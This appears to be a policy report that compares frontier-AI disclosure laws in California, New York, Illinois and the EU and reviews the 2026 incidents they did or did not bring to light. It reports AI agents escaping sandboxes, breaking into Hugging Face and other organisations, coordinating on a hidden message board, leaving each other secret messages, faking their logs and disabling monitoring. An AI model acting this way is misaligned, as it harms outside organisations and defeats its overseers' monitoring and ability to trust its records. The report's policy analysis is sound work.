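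The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework. The law sets no such penalty for smaller frontier developers. For a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for one with $50 billion in revenue it is 0.002%. The total penalty therefore depends heavily on how a court counts violations, for example whether skipping a promised test on ten models is one violation or ten.

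### Differences in New York, Illinois and the European Union

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | European Union: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | All general-purpose models; duties on severe risk presumed to apply above 10²⁵ operations |
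| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | $500 million | Same | Same | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ |
| Outside checks | The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties | Same | Annual independent audit | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
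| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Under the general EU whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour reporting period can start as soon as a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

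New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large frontier developers fund the office. Before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, these developers must file a statement that names their main owners and gives contacts for officials. Filing late or giving false information can cost $1,000 a day. The office can consider further reporting and publication requirements without a new statute, whereas California's legislature would have to amend its law to add them.

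The two states also word the framework duty slightly differently. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe in detail how it "handles" each one. That gives New York's officials a better argument against a vague framework, though nobody yet knows how much detail a court would expect.

Illinois enacted its frontier AI safety law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes Illinois as the third state to use the same core template. The law also requires an annual audit, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent in the other two states.

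The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It may require the auditor to read these on its premises, and it may restrict copying and note-taking.

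The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's disclosure duties, describes any material departures from them and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The law also entitles the state's emergency agency and attorney general only to a redacted copy, so officials may have difficulty telling whether a company has redacted too much.

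California also adopted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). These laws could help companies find a qualified auditor, but SB 53 still does not require them to hire one.

The states' approach may eventually become national law. The Institute for Security and Technology describes an OpenAI plan to write the three states' laws into federal law and then override the states. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would also override certain state laws, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

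### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It requires all developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the European Commission's AI Office, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data.

The EU AI Act adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes a model belongs in this class once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

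The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. They publish summaries of these documents only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore see more than Californian officials, but the European public has a weaker claim to information than the Californian public. In practice, Europeans can also read the reports that companies publish for California.

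The code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. DeepSeek's policy covers nearly the same four. The code covers cyberattacks in which a hacker uses a model as a tool, whether or not the model acts alone. Signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

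Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. The possible fines are much larger than in the United States. A fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

### How the laws treat open weights

None of the three state laws exempts open-weight models. Publishing weights makes a model available for modification and copying, so it counts as a release and requires a transparency report. A large developer's framework must cover both its open and closed models. But the laws do not require the developer to assess open release separately, although DeepSeek does so under its own policy.

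Some duties become less useful once the weights are public. A developer must report incidents it discovers, but it may never learn what people do with copies on their own computers. The cybersecurity part of the framework covers only unreleased weights.

The laws largely do not cover modified versions of models. In California and New York, a frontier developer is one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than a threshold amount of computing power. If a company downloads a frontier model and spends 10²² operations removing its safeguards, it has used only a ten-thousandth of the threshold, so it does not become a frontier developer and need not publish a report on its version. The original developer need not publish one either, since it did not release that version. This exempts thousands of small companies that adapt open models for harmless purposes, but it also leaves out the most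 dangerous modifications, which can take little computing power.

European law exempts developers of open models from preparing the technical documentation and the information for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Much of what the documents would contain is then already public.

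The EU's exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the summary of training data, because the weights reveal neither. Many companies that call their models "open" would not qualify for the exemption. The Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or restrict users above a certain size. Llama's licence has a size restriction, and the revenue-based exception in Mistral Medium 3.5's licence would probably disqualify that model too.

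The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their developers must prepare all the documents, test the models and report serious incidents, however open the licence. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the developer of a new one if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing safeguards would usually take far less, so the European rules also don't cover most dangerous modifications.

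Congress has not settled on an approach to open models. One House disclosure bill would exempt "fully open-source" models, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. A Senate bill would cover both open and closed models, according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*.

### Which models reach the computing thresholds

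A simple formula gives a good estimate of how much computing power a model's main training run takes:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each training token, the computer performs about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed for training.

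Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so each training token takes 6 × 49 billion, or about 2.94 × 10¹¹ operations. Mistral would have to train the model on about 340 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois. It would reach the EU's threshold at about 34 trillion tokens.

For comparison, DeepSeek and Meta published the figures for two open-weight models that they released in 2024:

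| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistral Large 4 at the EU threshold | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 10²⁵ |
| Mistral Large 4 at the state threshold | 49 billion | 340 trillion | 10²⁶ |

Mistral would need about 22 times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1 to reach the state threshold. DeepSeek built R1, the model that shook the stock market in January 2025, on DeepSeek-V3. By this estimate, the computing power used to train V3 was about a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of the states'. An open-weight model can therefore come close to the frontier without reaching the threshold in any of the three state laws.

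The formula covers only the main training run, but the state laws also count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the developer trains it on the ones that score well. If the developer trains on every token the model produces, each token takes about eight operations per active parameter, two to produce it and six to train on it.

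If Mistral used 30 trillion tokens in the main run, that run would have taken about 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations. About 3 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning would then push the model over the EU's threshold, but reaching the states' threshold would take about 230 trillion such tokens. Counting further training can therefore determine whether a model falls under the European rules, but it makes little difference for a model this far below the states' threshold.

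Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, creates another gap because the state laws do not mention the computing power used to produce those answers. The Commission's guidelines count computing power that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but it is unclear how they would treat answers it buys from a competitor.

The computing power used in training is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts and officials do not have to agree on how to measure danger. But developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing power, so a fixed threshold will exclude increasingly capable models over time. It can also cover models that are no longer at the frontier, because a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations stays above the threshold after better ones have appeared.

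California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. With an open-weight model, outsiders can count the parameters, but they usually have to trust the developer's figure for the number of training tokens. If Mistral did not disclose that number, nobody outside the company could be certain whether its model was above or below the EU's threshold.

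The European Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, and a developer above that threshold can argue that its model should not be classified this way. The American states have no similar procedure. If they could add unusually capable models, their laws would cover open-weight developers that build such models with less compute, but those developers would find it harder to know their duties in advance.

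### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The Crowell & Moring analysis describes a one-page document with four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems.
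2. An internal team checks that the controls work and repairs them when they do not.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The signatories agreed only that it might make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. They also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

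On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

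Members of the task force met the companies on 3 December and set dates for the Accord, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

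The auditors start a month before the standards are due, so at first they may have no settled standards to audit against. The board committees are supposed to meet by the day the standards are due, which is too early to have a full audit of compliance with those standards.

Still, the Accord would put outside auditors into these companies a year before Illinois requires them. It also covers models during training, when the state laws require no public report on a particular model. But the auditors report to the company's board, and nothing in the four layers requires a company to publish what they find. Illinois will require both publication and a specified degree of independence, and will fine companies that do not comply.

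### Disclosing how companies use AI to build AI

None of these laws requires a company to disclose how much of its research is done by AI systems. A company might mention this in a summary of risks from internal use, but could omit it if it considers the risk low. The information matters because AI systems that speed up AI research could help produce more capable systems, which could speed up the research further. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* reports early signs of this process, known as recursive self-improvement, and warns that existing institutions are not equipped for the problems it will create.

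Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised SB 53 for its lack of checks, has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, October 2026).

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) outlined a system in which developers would file reports on the automation of AI research every quarter and whenever there was a material change. The filings would be confidential, and the government would publish a combined report once a year. If officials had cause for concern, they could order an accredited private verifier to examine a company.

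Companies would need a common way of measuring automation, because the percentage of work automated can be misleading. Suppose AI systems do 80% of the work on a new model almost instantly, while people do the remaining 20% one step after another at their old speed. The project then takes about a fifth of the original time. If AI's share rises to 90%, it takes about a tenth of the original time, so the pace doubles. A rise from 40% to 50% would increase the pace by only a fifth. Officials would therefore need to know which tasks still depend on people and how long those tasks take.

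The duty to report material changes matters for the same reason. Without it, officials could hear of a jump from 80% to 90% almost three months late if it happened soon after a quarterly filing. Someone would still have to define a material change, preferably in terms of the pace of research.

Confidential filing makes sense here because a detailed account of how a company automates its research would be valuable to competitors and foreign governments. But it leaves officials relying on the company's own figures unless they have cause to send in a verifier. The Institute for Security and Technology says OpenAI's plan would have CAISI, the government's AI testing body, take its own measurements of recursive self-improvement. If both ideas were adopted, CAISI could compare its measurements with the companies' reports.

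### Public or confidential, fixed rules or company rules, self-reports or audits

The state laws make frameworks and test summaries public but keep incident reports and accounts of internal use confidential. As a result, the public learns about incidents only from an anonymous yearly summary. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary detailed enough to be useful may identify the company if only one incident occurs that year. A vaguer summary would tell readers little more than that something went wrong. A legislature could instead require developers to publish an account of each incident after fixing the fault, though some developers might then be slower to recognise an incident as reportable.

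Letting companies write their own frameworks lets them adopt better tests, but it makes the frameworks difficult to compare. One company might treat a model as dangerous once it gives a beginner real help with a biological weapon, and another only once it can help an expert design a new virus. Both could comply with SB 53. Even under Europe's more detailed code, signatories decide how much risk is acceptable. Regulators could make comparison easier without choosing the tests by requiring every company to report the same basic facts about them, such as how many attempts the testers made and which safeguards were switched on. New York's office appears to have the power to require this.

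An audit makes it harder for a company to lie about what it has done, but it does not make up for a weak framework. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, so a company that promised very little could pass by doing what it promised. The outside evaluators under Europe's code examine the model itself, so they may find a danger that the developer's framework overlooked.

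## What disclosure duties have brought to light so far

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, which provides nearly a year of evidence on whether compulsory disclosure gives outsiders information they would not otherwise get. In that time, AI models repeatedly got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. The public learned of these incidents from victims, journalists, company posts and a lawsuit. No incident is publicly known to have come to light through a report that SB 53 required.

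### Published frameworks and alleged breaches

OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts of their models' risks in 2026. Both had published such accounts before SB 53 existed, so the law deserves limited credit for them. Its main contribution is to make large developers' published frameworks legally binding, as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, explains in a guide to the rules.

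California has not said publicly which developers comply with SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that oversees the subject, told a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The first public accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards to keep it from acting on its own against OpenAI's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated.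 It said it was confident that it had complied.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, and it does not appear to have announced any penalty.

OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence, and its defence depends on that sentence being unclear. Critics of disclosure laws had predicted that a company could benefit in court from drafting its promises loosely. California could reduce the problem by making developers settle the meaning of an unclear commitment before they rely on it.

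A second accusation followed the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI's framework calls for certain safeguards before the company continues developing a model whose cyber abilities are "critical", its highest level. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the unreleased model behind the breach appeared to have reached that level. The founder of the Midas Project agreed. But OpenAI classifies its own models, so outsiders who disagree must rely on the evidence it makes public.

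A company can also weaken the promise itself. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that regularly grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 makes such a change visible but does not prevent it.

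There is even less evidence from Europe. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and it does not appear to have announced any fines. Developers who sign the code of practice send their full model reports to the AI Office, so the public would see little even if developers complied well.

### How the 2026 incidents became public

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The company had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, KQED reported. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July, a day after disclosing that another unreleased model had got out of its sandbox and posted material on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

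The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April.

In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company had not disclosed. Later that month, OpenAI said a review of its models' activity had found unexpected interactions with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November, California alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI's models had obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in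 June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

| Models and outside systems | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9–13 July | After Hugging Face had stopped the attack | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Victim, then voluntary post |
| OpenAI: a German website | May | Unclear | September | Press |
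| OpenAI: Australian government websites | June | Unclear | By 16 November | State lawsuit, if not earlier |
| OpenAI: SEC and Census Bureau websites | Before late September | During a review of model activity | Late September | Voluntary post |
| OpenAI: an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes, according to the state | Late September | Voluntary post |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unclear | 30 July | Voluntary post |
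| Meta: outside organisations | Unclear | Unclear | Days after OpenAI's July post | Voluntary post |

It is mostly unclear when the companies told the authorities. An OpenAI spokesperson said after the Hugging Face breach that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government bodies, but the reports give no date.

The public learned about the attack on Hugging Face three days after the last recorded action in it, and about OpenAI's role five days after that. The German case took about four months to become public, and the earliest Anthropic case took about three months. Hugging Face was able to detect the attack and had good reason to warn its users. Most organisations would be worse at noticing an intruder, and a developer that finds an intrusion the affected organisation missed can decide how much to disclose.

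Google's absence from the table is only weak evidence that its models behaved better. In July, KQED listed Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI among the developers that had disclosed no such escape, but warned that some might still have occurred, and Meta disclosed one within days.

### Whether the law required a report

Jonathan Snow, the deputy director for homeland security at California's emergency office, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The breach caused no known injury or catastrophic damage, so it could qualify only under the law's provision on deception.

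Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the breach against each part of that provision, which is identical in California, New York and Illinois. Writing in July, they were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the company had not said whether the agents tried to hide their actions. The evidence of deception became stronger in August, when outside investigators reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked entries were probably meant to mislead whoever read the logs.

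The law excludes only safety evaluations designed to elicit the deception, though press accounts have tended to describe it as excluding all safety evaluations. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws in a closed environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not designed the test to see whether the models would attack a real company.

The incident must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest requirement to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. One could still argue that the incident met it. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack that nobody had ordered and falsified records along the way, which is evidence about what a more capable group might do to a hospital or a power company. A court could accept that argument, but a company lawyer could reasonably advise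 that no report was due.

The case for reporting the other incidents in the table is no stronger under the statute. Unauthorised access to an outside system is not reportable in itself, so each incident would have to meet all the conditions on deception. The 20 September episode took place in a training run, so the exclusion for evaluations probably would not apply, but the state would still have to show deception and a raised catastrophic risk.

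Another discovery comes closer to meeting the legal definition. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, it would meet much of that definition.

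The public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report about the Hugging Face breach, because individual reports are confidential, but state officials have said that none was required. The emergency office's first anonymised summary of reports is due only after 1 January 2027. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports has the same starting date. Some companies may therefore have told the state things the public has not yet heard.

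The emergency office defends the narrow definition. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". An agency that receives hundreds of trivial notices may well miss the serious one. But a report under the present laws need contain little more than a date and a short summary, so Arnold and Llerena think legislators can ask for many more of them and keep the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. They also point out that the law requires a report only if an incident involved deception or a greater risk, yet officials often need the report to find out whether it did.

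### What a wider duty would have changed

The public would not have heard about the Hugging Face incident any sooner if California had required developers to report any unauthorised access by their models to an outside system within 15 days of discovering it. But OpenAI would have had to say more if the law had also let officials demand details. Arnold and Llerena would want to know, among other things, how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

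OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May. If that activity had been reportable, the state would have received a notice by mid-June, several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Officials could have asked how OpenAI was securing its test environment before it ran further tests. They might have accepted a vague answer, since a state emergency office has few specialists in the behaviour of AI agents. This is partly why Arnold and Llerena want states to share such reports with federal authorities.

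If the duty to report begins when a developer discovers an incident, a developer that does not look for incidents has nothing to report. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack after the victim had already dealt with it. A reporting law would therefore need a minimum standard for monitoring models under test. Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for risk assessments for the same reason.

They also worry that companies which volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those which keep quiet, and propose letting companies submit some reports in anonymous, combined form. OpenAI's experience partly supports this worry. It has published more about its failures than most competitors, and it is the company that California is suing. But it was also behind the most serious known incident, so the lawsuit is not clear evidence that candour is punished.

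In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, about a month after learning of the Hugging Face breach (Fortune, 2026). *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, also argues that California must make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. That bill would also have required annual outside audits. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom replied that he had since signed SB 53, which she described as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". An early version of SB 53 also included audits, but according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they would have started only in 2030, and legislators removed them to satisfy opponents. Even with those audits, SB 53 would not have required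 one at OpenAI in time.

### The investigation and lawsuit in California

The largest disclosure about these incidents came from a law enforcement inquiry. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models.

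California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*).

The higher figure counts losses of control that OpenAI reported. These were not necessarily successful attacks on anyone, and some of the undisclosed cases may have been minor. No other developer has had to produce a comparable number, so the figure does not show whether OpenAI's agents escape more often than other developers' agents.

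The state also alleges that the safeguards OpenAI introduced after July did not work well. On 20 September, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and reached an external chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in.

Even a subpoena has produced less than California wanted. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which the state accuses OpenAI of sending mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office says it still doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

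Others had already tried to get information without subpoenas. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announcement *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Members of Congress asked for important records and received little.

OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. He also said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory had found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

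The suit's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, are much older and broader than SB 53. The state seeks $2,500 from each of two named defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more. No penalty under SB 53 has become public.

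### What METR's reviewers could check

The incidents above mainly test disclosure, meaning whether the public and officials received information at all. METR provides most of the evidence on a separate question, whether outsiders could verify that information.

In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave the reviewers an unredacted copy, so readers of the redacted report have an assessment from people who saw the full text. The reviewers assessed the version of 11 February and a revised one received on 3 March, and they promised a further review if the text Anthropic published differed in important ways.

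In May, METR followed the same procedure for Anthropic's claims about AI systems automating research and development, covering Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* objected that people tend to give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys, as METR's earlier research had shown. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it. This criticism is useful, and an outsider without access to the company's evidence would have had more trouble making it.

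METR reviewed a case that Anthropic had written about models Anthropic had selected, and the conclusions did not extend to the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview. Such a review can show that a developer's argument is weak, but it is less likely to find a danger the developer never mentioned.

METR had more freedom in its Frontier Risk Report, also published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence about whether agents could cause harm inside the companies. Each company received a private report and could decide what non-public evidence about it METR disclosed, but none had editorial control, according to METR. The report covered only February and March, so it does not include what OpenAI's agents did in the following months.

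The investigation of the Hugging Face breach was much more limited. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra came from METR, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They examined events over the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May.

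The investigators learned that about 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

But at OpenAI's request, the investigators had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but not of how the company behaved. Calvin, the lawyer at Encode AI, praised the investigators' work but said it left open what OpenAI knew and when. A regulator would need to know this before deciding whether to let testing resume.

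METR has since called for much deeper investigations, in which independent researchers would establish whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. The Decoder reported that this could take weeks or months, though a narrower first investigation could make the basic facts public sooner.

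METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. This can still affect independence, because a reviewer that relies on developers for access has some reason to stay on good terms with them. METR has criticised Anthropic in print, which suggests that this pressure has not silenced it. However, it had less control over the terms of access, and OpenAI's terms in August kept the most awkward questions out of the report.

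Hugging Face could investigate without anyone's permission because it had its own logs. It used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions by the intruding agents and concluded that they had accessed five customer datasets. Its account is a valuable check on OpenAI's, but as the victim, Hugging Face could see only what happened on its own systems.

### Pledges to embed evaluators

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

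An evaluator embedded in a company would not have to wait for an invitation after something goes wrong. If one had been watching OpenAI's test logs in May, an outsider might have learned of the irregular activity two months before the attack. That depends on what the evaluator is allowed to see and whom they are allowed to tell. A company could embed evaluators and still restrict them to questions it is comfortable with, as OpenAI restricted the August investigation.

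The terms METR obtained for its Frontier Risk Report would be a reasonable minimum, with companies able to protect sensitive evidence but not to edit the findings. An embedded evaluator would also need to be free to investigate the company's own decisions when examining an incident, and to alert the authorities without asking permission first.

A voluntary pledge gives nobody a right to those terms. From 2028, Illinois will give auditors a legal right to the records they reasonably need, but they will be checking whether a company has followed its own framework and met its disclosure duties. Under the present definition of an incident, a developer could have another breach like the one at Hugging Face, report nothing to the state, and still pass the disclosure part of the audit.

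## What outsiders can check with open weights and with company disclosures

OpenAI could set the terms of the August investigation because the investigators needed access that only OpenAI could give. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights doesn't need the developer's cooperation to test it. Supporters of open release are therefore largely right that publishing a model exposes its behavior to public scrutiny, though it reveals much less about how the developer behaves.

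### What the weights make possible

A researcher who tests a closed model sends it text and gets text back. The developer can change the model, its filters or its standing instructions at any time, and once it withdraws the model nobody can repeat the experiment. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model stays the same, so two laboratories can confirm that their files are identical, run them with the same settings and compare results years later.

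Outsiders can also check whether an advertised result came from the model they received. In April 2025 Meta advertised a score that put Llama 4 Maverick second on LMArena, a website where people vote on answers from anonymous models. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version that people could download ranked 32nd.

With the weights, researchers can record a model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output, and alter them to see what changes. They can train the model further and compare it before and after. They can also run tests that a closed developer's terms of service forbid, without risking an account ban.

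Outsiders can also do some retraining on closed models. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's paid training service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. But the service did not let them look inside the model to see what had changed.

### Three studies that needed open weights

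Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for that change in Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained it on bad medical advice until it gave harmful answers on other subjects as well. Then they averaged its activations over harmful answers and over harmless ones, and took the difference. This gave them a direction d, scaled to length 1, in the space of possible activations. They removed that direction from each activation h:

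h′ = h − (h · d)d

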